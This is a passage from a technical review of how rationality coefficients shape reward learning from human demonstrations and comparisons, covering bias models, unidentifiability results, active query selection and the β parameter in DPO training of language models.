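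The protection for comparisons is probably less complete with real people. Someone who watches a robot speed along the edge of a ditch and survive may mark the run down for being reckless, so their opinion of the risk affects their answer. Other biases affect both demonstrations and comparisons. In one test, Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who discount the later parts of the trajectories they compare. Even when the learner's model included this bias, it could recover the reward well only over a narrower range of discount factors from comparisons than from demonstrations.

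### Short-sightedness, extremes and optimism

For their main tests of bias, Ghosal and colleagues used the same colored gridworlds as before and simulated demonstrators with three biases.

- Short-sighted demonstrators discount future rewards too steeply.
- Demonstrators with an "extremal" bias care about the most intense moment of an experience and neglect the rest. A parameter α sets how far ahead they look for that moment, from the next step only (α = 0) to the whole trajectory (α = 1).
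- Optimists inflate the probability of each outcome by a factor of exp(τ × the outcome's value), and pessimists have a negative τ. At τ = 5, a 10% chance of an outcome one unit better than the alternative looks like a 94% chance.

The demonstrators chose with a β of 1 in every case, given their distorted view of what each action was worth. The default learner also assumed a β of 1, so it was right about their noise level and wrong only about the bias. A second learner used a β fitted during calibration, and a third modeled the true bias.

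With short-sighted and extremal demonstrators, the fitted β gave lower regret than the default, even though the default was the true noise level. The best β for learning the reward therefore differed from the one that described the demonstrator's noise. When the researchers combined the two biases, each with its parameter at 0.5, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the true model of the bias. Fitting β reduced regret by about four fifths as much as using the true model did. However, the standard errors are around 0.1, too large to establish that the true model beats the fitted β. Even the advantage of fitting over the default is only about 1.8 standard errors if the averages are independent.

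For the optimism bias, the fitted and default learners performed about the same, and regret rose as τ moved away from zero in either direction.

To find out why, Ghosal and colleagues calculated the best-fitting β with unlimited data and checked whether it stayed the same when the demonstrator pursued a different reward, since a calibrated value is useless if it changes with the reward. It barely changed for short-sighted demonstrators but varied much more for optimists. They also checked how closely the Boltzmann model could reproduce the biased behaviour under each candidate reward function.

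| Demonstrator | Does β carry over between rewards? | Can the Boltzmann model reproduce the behaviour? | Does the true reward stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely short-sighted (discount factor 0.1) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extremely optimistic or pessimistic (τ = ±40) | Less well | No, under any reward | No |

The first row is more instructive because the Boltzmann model does very well on both checks, yet the fitted learner did worse than the one that knew the bias. All the candidate reward functions reproduced the behaviour about equally well. This is probably because the Boltzmann model assumes that people care about rewards many steps away. These demonstrators ignore such rewards, so the fitted β has to be low, and at a low β every reward function predicts nearly random behaviour. A designer who checks only that β is stable and that the model fits would miss this failure, so they also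 need to check that other reward functions fit worse.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the bias

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that if we drop the Boltzmann model, no amount of behavioural data is enough to infer the bias along with the reward.

A person can be modelled as a reward function R and a planner p, where the planner is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation can pick any reward function and pair it with a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward is. Every such pair fits perfectly, so the behaviour rules out no reward function. The observer therefore can't rule out that acting on the chosen reward function will incur at least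 half of the worst possible regret.

In most of machine learning, a preference for simple explanations is enough to overcome results like this. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't enough here, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. In another, the person's reward is 1 for whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and they pursue it perfectly. Each is hardly longer to write down than the behaviour itself, whereas a sensible account must also list the person's actual biases. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and one can invent languages in which the sensible account is the shortest.

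A third kind of explanation reverses the person's wishes. If someone with reward R is fairly good at getting what they want, the same behaviour fits someone with reward −R who is equally good at getting what they don't want. In the Boltzmann model, this is because β × r equals (−β) × (−r). An earlier section showed that data from one source can't separate β from the size of the reward. Without a further assumption, such data can't determine the reward's sign either. Adding comparisons to demonstrations doesn't help, because β_D, β_C and the reward can all change sign together.

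Researchers don't worry about this in practice because they require β to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this requirement a normative assumption, an assumption about what people want or how well they pursue it that can't be learned from observation alone. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share many such assumptions. Calibration adds another normative assumption, that people pursue the reward a designer assigns them.

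### Learning the bias with some help

Shah and colleagues tested how much a learner must be given or assume to infer a person's rewards. They represented the planner with a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of a standard planning algorithm, and assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then tested two versions, each with a further assumption. In the first, the learner was given the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrated gridworlds, learned the planner from those, and used it to infer the other 1,000 rewards. In the second, the learner was given no rewards, but the network started out imitating a perfect planner, and the learner then adjusted the planner and rewards together.

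The simulated demonstrators included a perfect planner and five biased planners: one short-sighted, one overconfident, one underconfident and two kinds of procrastinator. Each also had a noisy version. The table shows the reward earned by acting on the inferred reward function, as a share of the maximum, averaged over all the demonstrators.

| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Reward earned |
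|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Network trained to imitate Boltzmann-rational planning | 79.7% |
| Network trained on the demonstrator, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Network trained on the demonstrator, starting near perfect planning | 86.4% |
| The same without that starting point | 2.6% |
| Exact planning algorithm, with no learned bias | 71.9% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming either standard model. The drop to 2.6% without the starting point is roughly what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since nothing else steers the learner towards a sensible pair of planner and reward.

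Shah and colleagues were nevertheless pessimistic, because the network was a poor planner. When the demonstrator was perfect, the exact algorithm earned 98.1% and the network trained with known rewards earned only 86.9%. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their own averages seem to support a milder conclusion, that exact planning is better only when its model of the person is roughly right. The exact algorithm also earned 96% or more with noiseless procrastinators, but over all the demonstrators it averaged less than either of the learned planners.

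Learning a whole planner takes far more data than fitting β. Seven thousand tasks with known rewards is far more than anyone will collect from one person, whereas Ghosal and colleagues fitted β from 20 responses. Shah and colleagues suggest a compromise between learning everything from data and building in what psychologists already know about biases.

### Biases that make people easier to read

An accurate model of a bias helps an observer avoid mistakes, and it can also let them learn more from a person's choices. Suppose someone must choose between a small reward now and a reward of 10 three steps later. A patient person waits for the 10 whether the small reward is worth 1 or 5, so their choice doesn't reveal which it is. A person who halves the value of a reward for each step of delay sees the 10 as worth 1.25. They wait if the small reward is worth 1 and take it if it is worth 5, so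 an observer who knows how impatient they are can tell which it is from one choice. If they take the small reward, an observer who assumes they are patient will conclude that it is worth more than 10.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in simulations that irrationality can both hinder and help reward learning. They produced a range of biases by altering the standard planning equation one part at a time, such as the discounting or the probabilities. A learner watched the biased demonstrator and updated its belief over 64 candidate reward functions. When the learner knew the exact bias, every type except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did. One of the types was Boltzmann noise, where a β of 10 was more informative than a β of infinity. This agrees with the earlier result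 that a person who never errs reveals nothing about how large a reward gap is.

When the learner wrongly treated biased people as merely noisy, it sometimes ended up with a worse belief than it had before seeing any behaviour. At β = 0 its belief would not have changed, so in those cases the assumed coefficient was too high for the amount of useful information in the behaviour. This fits Ghosal and colleagues' finding that adjusting β can limit the damage from a bias. But limiting the damage does not necessarily mean using the information in the biased behaviour. With the longest demonstrations, the most informative bias in Chan and colleagues' tests was moderate optimism, and Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β gains nothing for that type of bias.

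Chan and colleagues also report that a learner that assumed the right type of bias, but only roughly the right strength, did better than one that treated errors as random noise. This makes the result more useful, since nobody will know a real person's discount rate precisely. But each of their demonstrators had only one bias, and real people have several at once.

Errors that fade with experience are also systematic, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves what an observer can infer from them. Suppose a film viewer tries many genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer knows only that the viewer's average loss per choice shrinks to zero, the observer can find the best option by copying the viewer's latest choice. But no method can recover how much better that option is than the others, because a viewer who has settled on thrillers no longer shows how far behind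 comedies are. If the viewer instead comes to know the true rewards but keeps choosing with Boltzmann noise, the remaining mistakes reveal those differences. The observer can then recover the rewards from how often the viewer picks each option, given the right β and a fixed total for the rewards.

### A coefficient for each state

Several researchers have tried the middle course of keeping the Boltzmann form but using more than one coefficient. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant with a function β(s), so that a person can be careful in some states and careless in others. A trajectory then has probability proportional to

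exp(Σ β(s) · r(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s along the trajectory. Both β(s) and r(s) are weighted sums of the state's features.

A rationality coefficient that varies by state, β(s), could represent a demonstrator who is skilled in open space and clumsy in narrow corridors. But β(s) and the reward r(s) appear only as a product, which creates a new ambiguity. Someone who dislikes a wet floor at −4, with a β of 0.25 there and 1 elsewhere, behaves exactly like someone who dislikes it at −1 and has a β of 1 everywhere. When both functions use the same features, swapping their weights leaves the formula unchanged, so we can't tell from one demonstrator which set of weights is the reward. Lerner's remedy is to observe several people with the same goals and different skills, and to treat what they have in common as the reward. This works only if the two functions have the assumed form.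 If β(s) could be any positive function, a mistake that everyone makes in the same place would still look like part of the reward.

The formula also may not describe clumsiness at all. It multiplies each state's reward by that state's coefficient, so a low β on the wet floor makes the person care less about the reward there, even when planning from the other side of the building. To describe someone who makes mistakes once they are on the wet floor, the coefficient would have to multiply the long-run value of the actions they take there.

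Lerner reports one preliminary success, recovering the weights of a simulated agent in a small gridworld. Lerner had planned but not yet run the more demanding tests on recordings of 88 people playing a cooperative cooking game.

### A coefficient for each feature

People may also pay attention to some aspects of a task and forget others. Merker and colleagues give every feature its own coefficient in their work on robots that ask for further demonstrations. The probability of a trajectory ξ is proportional to

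exp(Σ βᵢ · wᵢ · Φᵢ(ξ)),

where the sum runs over the features. In their main example, someone guides a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee. The person keeps the mug upright but forgets about a nearby laptop, so the mug's coefficient is high and the laptop's is close to zero.

Giving each feature its own β separates how much a person cares about the feature from how well they account for it, so a weak effect of the laptop on the demonstrations need not mean that the laptop is unimportant. But it also makes the identification problem worse. A single β leaves only the overall size of the reward unknown, while with a coefficient for each feature, the data determine only the products βᵢwᵢ and therefore none of the relative weights. A product of 0.1 for the laptop could mean that the laptop is unimportant (w = 0.1, β = 1) or that the person forgot it (w = 1, β = 0.1).

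Merker and colleagues resolve this in three steps. First, a language model judges which features a typical person would care about in the task, and the robot sets the others aside. The robot then measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations. A feature that people control carefully varies little, and simulations show how much variation to expect when people ignore it. If the laptop distance varies widely, people may have neglected it. Finally, the robot tells them it is unsure about the laptop and asks for new demonstrations that take the laptop into account. The language model's judgement is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because it is a judgement about what people probably want that comes from outside the demonstrations.

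The first batch of demonstrations gets a low coefficient for the laptop and a high one for every other feature, and the second batch reverses this. The high value is the same in both batches. If the low value is close to zero, the first batch provides no information about the laptop and the second provides information only about the laptop. The batches then have no features in common, so the trade-off between spilling coffee and approaching the laptop depends on the assumption that people concentrate equally hard in both. If people who have just heard about the laptop are twice as careful with it, its learned weight will be twice as large as it should be.

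In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave extra demonstrations under three conditions: the robot gave no guidance, first showed what it had learned, or named the neglected feature. The table gives the average change in performance, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst trajectories available.

| Extra demonstrations | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
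| After watching the robot | −0.016 |
| After the robot named the feature, with separate coefficients | +0.021 |
| The same demonstrations with equal coefficients | −0.017 |

The last two rows use identical data, so the coefficients alone turned a small loss into a small gain. When the researchers used the separate coefficients in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Naming the feature seems to have helped mainly because it gave the designer a reason to use unequal coefficients, though people did change their behaviour somewhat. Their demonstrations varied more on the features the robot had not mentioned, which is consistent with people paying less attention to those features.

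The gains are small, and the study leaves out the hardest case, which is a person who is indifferent to the laptop. The researchers told participants in advance that all four features mattered, so none of them fit that description. An indifferent person might start avoiding the laptop just because the robot had asked.

### Comparisons that direct attention

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies the same idea to comparisons, which take much less physical effort than guiding a robot arm. Each question has its own list of coefficients, one for each feature. If the robot asks which of two trajectories is better without further comment, every feature gets the same coefficient. If it asks the person to focus on the laptop, the laptop feature keeps that coefficient and the others drop to zero.

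The method also keeps the robot's belief from the demonstrations only for the features that people controlled well. It discards the belief about neglected features and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. In simulations with a robot arm, starting from this corrected belief instead of the uncorrected one improved performance by an average of 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten.

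In the simulations with two neglected features, directing attention made little difference when added to the corrected starting point. With one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The robot learned about the laptop from the answers, but not how to balance the laptop against the mug. The method also limits the length of the weight vector to 1, so as the laptop's weight grew, the others had to shrink. For example, if the laptop's weight rises to 0.8, other weights with a combined length of 0.9 must shrink to 0.6.

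In a study with 12 people and ten comparisons per task, the corrected starting point and the request to focus each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they improved it more than their separate effects would suggest. Participants also found the focused questions easier to answer. Ten comparisons may have been too few for the later decline to appear.

The coefficients of zero rest on a strong assumption, that people ignore all other features when a robot asks them to concentrate on one. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features personally. Suppose the true weights are 0.3 for distance from the laptop and 0.8 for keeping the mug upright, and the robot shows one trajectory that is a unit better on the laptop and a unit worse on the mug. Someone who follows the request exactly prefers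 this trajectory by 0.3. Someone who still gives the mug its full weight prefers the other by 0.5. Because the model gives the mug no weight in these answers, it would fit the second person's answers with a laptop weight of −0.5, which implies that the robot should move closer to the laptop. In this example, the inferred sign is wrong whenever people give the mug more than about 38% of its normal weight.

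If laptop distance and mug angle vary independently across the questions, the mug's influence will mostly average out and act like extra noise. On a crowded table they may well vary together, because a robot arm that swings wide of a laptop may have to tilt the mug. Merker and colleagues suggest asking people to consider more features as the robot becomes surer about the neglected one, which would also show how people trade the features off. They have not yet worked out when to do this, or whether changing the instructions midway would confuse people.

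## How the coefficients decide what to ask for

Many reward learners choose their own questions, and some also choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. To choose well, a learner has to predict how much it would learn from each possible answer. That prediction depends on β_D and β_C, so a wrong coefficient can lead the learner to ask poor questions and collect less useful data.

### Expected information gain

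The usual way to rank questions is by expected information gain. The learner measures its uncertainty about the reward as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. For each possible question, it computes the probability of each answer and the entropy that would remain after that answer. The expected information gain is the average reduction in entropy. Jeon and colleagues proposed choosing between feedback types this way, and Ghosal and colleagues do so with demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. Their learner also picks the starting square for a demonstration and the two trajectories for a comparison.

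Bıyık and colleagues use an equivalent form that makes the role of β easier to see:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | r).

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's reward r were known, averaged over the learner's belief about r. A good question therefore has an answer that is hard for the learner to predict but easy for the person to give. The coefficient β determines how easy the question is for the person in the learner's model.

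Suppose a passenger's reward either rises or falls by one unit for every extra mile per hour, and the learner thinks both are equally likely.

| Speeds to compare | Picks the preferred speed at β_C = 1 | Information at β_C = 1 | Information as β_C goes to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.9 or 25.1 mph | 55% | 0.007 bits | 1 bit |
| 24 or 26 mph | 88% | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| 20 or 30 mph | 99.995% | 0.999 bits | 1 bit |

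A learner that assumes perfect rationality does not penalise the first question, although hardly anyone could answer it reliably. Volume removal, an older selection method, has a related flaw because it favours questions whose answers seem equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking someone to compare a trajectory with itself is optimal by that standard. In their user studies, people found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer.

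The learner uses the coefficient again when the answer arrives, because it updates its belief with the same choice model. Changing β_D therefore changes both how often the learner asks for demonstrations and how much it infers from each one.

### The case for demonstrations first

DemPref collects demonstrations before comparisons, and Bıyık and colleagues support this order with a theorem that it yields at least as much information as the reverse. In either order, the total is the information in the demonstrations plus whatever the answers add. But the learner can use the demonstrations to choose its questions only if it collects the demonstrations first.

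The argument treats demonstrations as passive data because the robot doesn't control what people demonstrate and would get the same demonstrations at any time. Questions are active data because the robot designs them. If the robot can also choose where a demonstration starts, both sources are active and the theorem no longer applies. Bıyık and colleagues note that the best order for several active sources may depend on how informative and how demanding they are.

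The proof also has a gap. For a single question, the best choice made with the demonstrations can't be worse than a choice made without them. But DemPref picks each question for its immediate gain, so a learner that chose questions without the demonstrations could still end up with a better series. The paper notes that this greedy use of information gain has no theoretical guarantee.

The theorem compares two orders of collecting the same kinds of data, so it doesn't show that a demonstration is worth requesting. If β_D were zero, demonstrations would carry no information, but the theorem would still hold because they would be equally useless at the start and at the end. The theorem also measures information under the learner's own model. A learner with too high a β_D would start from an overconfident belief and use it to choose its questions.

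The simulations support starting with demonstrations but suggest that the order matters little. In four tasks, Bıyık and colleagues combined one demonstration with 15 comparisons and repeated the test for 100 random reward functions. Putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. They used a single demonstration because adding more made the difference between the orders very small.

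Jeon and colleagues tested the choice between types more directly. In the gridworld experiment described earlier, the robot could choose a demonstration or a comparison in each of ten rounds. Demonstrations were better early on, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

The selection rule slightly favoured demonstrations. It scored a demonstration by the average number of reward functions that would remain, but a comparison by the number remaining after the less helpful answer. Suppose a comparison would split 100 candidates into 60 and 40. It would leave 52 on average but score 60, so the rule would choose a demonstration that leaves 55 on average instead. The bias probably had little effect, because the robot could look for pairs that split the candidates almost evenly, which makes the average and the worse outcome nearly equal. The bigger limitation is that the simulated people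 never erred, so the experiment shows which type of feedback to request when β is infinite.

### When comparisons carry more information

Ghosal and colleagues gave all question types the same finite β and calculated the information gain of the best available question of each type. Demonstrations were more informative at high β, but comparisons were more informative at low β, even though a demonstrator chooses among far more options.

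A toy problem in the paper's appendix, given here with illustrative numbers, shows why. A person wants a robot to move either fast, slowly, high or low, and the learner considers all four equally likely. There are four extreme options (very fast, very slow, very high and very low) and 200 mild ones, 50 in each direction. For someone who wants speed, the very fast option is worth 3 and the very slow one is worth −3. Each mildly fast option is worth 1, each mildly slow one is worth −1, and every high or low option, whether extreme or mild, is worth 0.5. The other three wishes work the same way.

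| Shared β | Demonstrator picks an extreme option | Information in a demonstration | Information in the best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.09 bits | 0.36 bits |
| 1 | 7% | 0.30 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 2 | 39% | 1.05 bits | 0.97 bits |
| 3 | 85% | 1.80 bits | 1.00 bits |

At β = 0.5, demonstrators nearly always pick a mild option because there are so many of them. Seeing someone pick a mildly fast option raises the probability that they want speed from 25% to only 34%, while seeing them pick the very fast option would raise it to 62%. A comparison can exclude the mild options by offering only the very fast and very slow ones. At β = 3, demonstrators usually pick the extreme option they want, so their choice almost settles which of the four wishes they have. Such a demonstration gives nearly 2 bits of information, while a comparison can give at most one.

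In Ghosal and colleagues' version, the switch between demonstrations and comparisons comes at a β of about 1, but that point depends on the options. If speed were the only thing in doubt, the comparison would be chosen at every β. If the person might care about any of twenty things, a comparison of two speeds would usually concern something they are indifferent to, which favours demonstrations.

When β is very small, the choice formula implies that comparing two options gives about β²V/8 nats of information, where V is the variance of their reward gap across the learner's candidate reward functions. A demonstration, treated as a single choice from the whole set, gives about β²/4 times the average V of randomly drawn pairs. The best comparison therefore gives more information than a demonstration if its V is more than twice that average. In the robot example, V is 18 for the very fast and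 very slow options and averages about 1.3 across random pairs, so comparing those two options is much more informative than a demonstration.

The same rule implies that a randomly chosen comparison carries only half as much information as a demonstration, so at low β the advantage of comparisons comes entirely from choosing the pair well. Larian and colleagues found that poorly chosen pairs were a problem even when the teacher never erred. In gridworlds with lava, random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched the lava, so the learner gained little from many comparisons. Emergency stops did better because people tend to press the button just before the robot enters the lava.

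These findings are compatible with the case for collecting demonstrations first. Jeon and colleagues studied perfectly rational people, the high-β end of the table. The DemPref theorem is about which type to collect first, while Ghosal and colleagues ask which type is worth collecting. If a designer already has demonstrations, it makes sense to use them before choosing any questions. If people would have to struggle with a keyboard to produce them, a well-chosen comparison may be the better first request. The usual practice of collecting demonstrations and then comparisons is safe only when β_D is reasonably high.

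### Selection errors and inference errors

The robot example also shows that a wrong coefficient can cause errors of both selection and inference. Suppose β_D is really 0.5 and β_C is 2, but the learner assumes 2 for both. It calculates an expected 1.05 bits from a demonstration and 0.97 from the best comparison, so it makes an error of selection by asking for a demonstration, which actually carries 0.09 bits. If the person then picks a mildly fast option, the learner makes an error of inference by assigning a 57% probability to the person wanting speed, when the correct probability is 34%.

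Ghosal and colleagues ran four versions of the same learner to measure separately how the coefficients affect selecting questions and interpreting answers. Each version used either the correct coefficients or a default for each step. In the main test, the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, and the default was 1 for all three. Correct values were particularly important for selection, because they let the learner ask for comparisons and avoid nearly random demonstrations. Interpreting those comparisons with a β of 1 underestimates their reliability, which is less harmful in these gridworlds than overestimating it.

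Choosing queries well probably also limited the harm from the default's hundredfold error in β_D/β_C, because a learner that asks mostly for comparisons has few demonstrations to weight incorrectly.

In a second test, the default was 10 and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for emergency stops. The coefficients used for inference mattered more in this test. The default learner still requested mainly demonstrations, the most reliable type, but its coefficient for them was ten times too high, so its inferences were far too confident. Its choice of demonstrations was partly luck, because a learner with a high β for every type tends to select them whether or not people are good at giving them.

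A third test also used a default that was too high for every type, but this time comparisons were the most reliable. Correct selection was again very important, because the learner had to identify comparisons as the type to ask for. Correct inference mattered more than in the first test because the default now overrated comparisons as well.

So β matters more for selection in some cases and for inference in others. A default β harms selection most when it leads the learner to request the wrong type of feedback, and it harms inference most when it is too high for the type the learner ends up using. All three tests used simulated people who followed the Boltzmann model exactly, and the hundredfold difference in the first test is extreme. A smaller difference would presumably make correct selection less valuable.

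### A test with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also tried active selection in their user study. The seven participants had five assigned rewards each, and each reward was the learning target in one trial, for 35 trials in total. The time pressure and sliding controls described earlier were meant to make demonstrations hard. Comparisons were easy, and participants answered them almost perfectly.

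The table compares the fitted coefficients with a default of 1, using paired t-tests.

| Feedback | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.02 | Fitted coefficients better |
| Comparisons only | 0.34 | No clear difference |
| Active selection from both | 0.0001 | Fitted coefficients better, by a particularly large margin |

The pattern fits the simulations. A default coefficient of 1 is too high for clumsy demonstrations, which harms learning, and too low for careful comparisons, which does little harm. When the learner can choose which to ask for, the fitted coefficients also lead it to favour comparisons.

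The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-values imply, because the t-test treats the 35 trials as independent. The trials come from only seven people, and a person who is clumsy with one reward is probably clumsy with the next. In the worst case, where each person's five trials are copies of one another, the p-values would be about 0.3 for demonstrations and 0.1 for active selection. The correct values lie somewhere between these and the reported ones.

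The active selection was also limited to recorded responses. Participants gave all 25 demonstrations and then all 25 comparisons, so the learner could not design new questions for them. This order may have helped the comparisons, because people had practiced the task more by then.

The assigned rewards are another reason for caution. Participants could calculate which trajectory was better, so their β_C was probably higher than it would be for their own preferences. The study is good evidence that fitted coefficients help when one type of feedback is much harder to give than another. It doesn't show how large that difference is in ordinary use, or that comparisons would usually be the better choice.

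### Effort, cost and newer methods

Ghosal and colleagues leave out the time and effort that each type of feedback requires, which can easily change which type is better to ask for. At β = 2 in the robot example, a demonstration carries 8% more information than a comparison. But if a demonstration takes twice as long to give, comparisons provide far more information per minute.

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop asking when every question's gain is smaller than its penalty. This rule also depends on β. Suppose the learner is unsure which of two options is better, and β times the reward gap between them is actually 0.2, but the learner assumes it is 2. The learner will estimate that the first answer provides 0.47 bits, when it actually provides 0.007. If the penalty is 0.1 bits, the learner will ask when it should have stopped. In the robot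 study, the system needed about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, and several participants complained about the wait.

Merker and colleagues used a standard workload questionnaire to compare the effort the two types of feedback require. People who answered comparisons reported a physical demand of 3.8, against 31.7 for people who guided a robot arm by hand. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The figures come from two separate groups of 12, so they are only a rough guide to relative effort.

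Other recent methods account for the cost of feedback when choosing which kind to request. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, teach a robot to avoid unsafe side effects. Their learner first picks the critical situations to ask about. It then chooses a feedback format by information gain, taking into account each format's cost and the chance that the person won't respond.

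Hagenow and Shah (2025), in *REALM*, apply a similar idea to robots that need help mid-task. The robot can carry on alone, offer a few paths to choose from, ask for a correction, or hand over the controls. It estimates how uncertain its next actions would remain under each option and penalises options that demand more effort. The designer sets these penalties by hand. A coefficient β describes how precisely people steer, but the formula for choosing a path has no noise term, which amounts to assuming that people always pick the path they want. The method doesn't learn a reward, but its choice between a quick selection and full control still depends on assumptions about how reliable people are at each. Hagenow and Shah describe INQUIRE as the earlier method closest to theirs; it chooses among demonstrations, corrections and comparisons by how much each should reveal about the reward.

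Lazzati and Metelli suggest a more cautious criterion, which is to request the feedback whose least helpful answer would reduce the possible error most. For example, the learner might choose between an expert who acts perfectly in one environment and a noisier expert in another. Because it plans for the worst answer, the learner doesn't need to predict how likely each answer is. It still needs a model of each expert to determine what an answer would rule out, so a wrong noise level could mislead it.

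Merker and colleagues' work on directing people's attention shows how starting with demonstrations can backfire. If people neglected a feature while demonstrating, the robot begins with a misleading belief about that feature and uses its first questions to correct it. In one simulation, the demonstrations neglected the distance to a bystander and the direction a utensil pointed. After four comparisons, a robot that had discarded its belief about those two features was 30.8% ahead of one that had kept it, the largest gap in the simulations.

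Using a separate coefficient for each feature also affects which comparisons the robot asks for. When the robot asks people to focus on a laptop, it sets the coefficients of all other features to zero, so it expects to learn nothing from comparing two trajectories that keep the same distance from the laptop. This keeps its questions on the laptop, the neglected feature. But the robot also expects to learn nothing about how much another feature, such as the mug, matters, even from a question that trades the mug off against the laptop.

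## The coefficients in language-model training

Language models also learn from demonstrations, which are answers that people write to a prompt, and comparisons, which are people's choices between two answers. The usual training recipes don't include β_D or β_C by name, but several of their settings have the same effect, and researchers call more than one of them β.

### Three stages of training

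A language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard three-stage method for training a language model on human feedback.

1. Supervised fine-tuning makes the written answers more probable by maximising the sum of log π(y | x) over the demonstrations. This objective contains no reward and no coefficient.
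2. A second network, the reward model, learns r(x, y) from the comparisons by maximising the sum of log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where y₁ is the answer the person chose. This is the Bradley–Terry model with β_C = 1.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write high-reward answers, with a penalty for departing from a reference model. The reference is normally the fine-tuned model from the first stage.

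For each prompt, the third stage maximises

Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) − κ Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. Most papers write β for its weight, but this report uses κ to distinguish it from the rationality coefficients.

In language-model training too, β_C = 1 is only the usual default. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) defines a noise scale for raters but sets it to 1 "for simplicity". *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) omits the coefficient from its formula for demonstrations, which has the same effect. Under this convention, if one group of raters is twice as consistent as another, its learned rewards are twice as large, so in the third stage the language model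 can move further from the reference under the same κ.

### From the penalty to DPO

The same Lagrange-multiplier steps as in the earlier maximum-entropy derivation give the best π for the third stage, π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/κ) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the normaliser. This is the Boltzmann formula with a coefficient of 1/κ, except that it also weights each option by its reference probability. So far, the formula describes only how the trained model will behave.

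To connect it to people, suppose the demonstrators write in the same way, with their own coefficient:

P(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(β_D · r(x, y)) / Z(x).

The reference model now stands in for the choice set. Gibberish that nobody would write has almost no probability under the reference model, so it hardly affects the normaliser.

1. Take logarithms and solve for the reward. Writing ℓ(y) for log [P(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], this gives r(x, y) = ℓ(y)/β_D + log Z(x)/β_D. The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt.
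2. Subtract the rewards of two answers. The constant cancels, leaving r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = [ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂)] / β_D.
3. Put this difference into the comparison formula. The probability that a rater prefers y₁ is σ((β_C/β_D) · [ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂)]).

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains a language model on comparisons with a formula of this form. It maximises the sum of log σ(β · [ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂)]). Because it computes ℓ from the model being trained, it needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. In their derivation, β is the penalty weight κ. If the same model also has to describe the demonstrators, β must equal β_C/β_D.

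Fine-tuning fits this scheme without any change. The likelihood of the demonstrations is the probability the model gives them, so the same model fits best whatever β_D is. The coefficient only affects the size of the reward computed from the model afterwards. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, reach the same form of reward through a longer derivation and conclude that fine-tuning and DPO learn the same kind of implicit reward.

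### What a value of 0.1 would mean

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) describes 0.1 as a common default for DPO's β. If β is β_C/β_D, this value means that writers respond ten times as strongly to reward as raters do. For two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, the odds that a writer produces A rather than B are then the odds that a rater prefers A to B, raised to the tenth power. If raters prefer A 60% of the time, writers produce it 58 times as often as B, and if raters prefer it 73% of the time, 22,000 times as often.

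This may be plausible, though it sounds extreme. Writers choose from far more options than raters do, which by itself calls for a higher β_D. Small differences also compound over a long answer. Making each of 200 tokens (word pieces) about 5% more likely is enough to reach the factor of 22,000.

However, researchers tune β for performance rather than basing it on studies of writers or raters. Wang and colleagues use 0.01, and *AdaDPO* (2026) searches over 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Read as ratios, these values make writers between 10 and 200 times as sensitive as raters. Both papers train on the same collection of comparisons, UltraFeedback, so the different values can't reflect differences in how reliable the comparisons are. *AdaDPO* also adjusts β for each example to balance the training updates.

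### Where the reading fails

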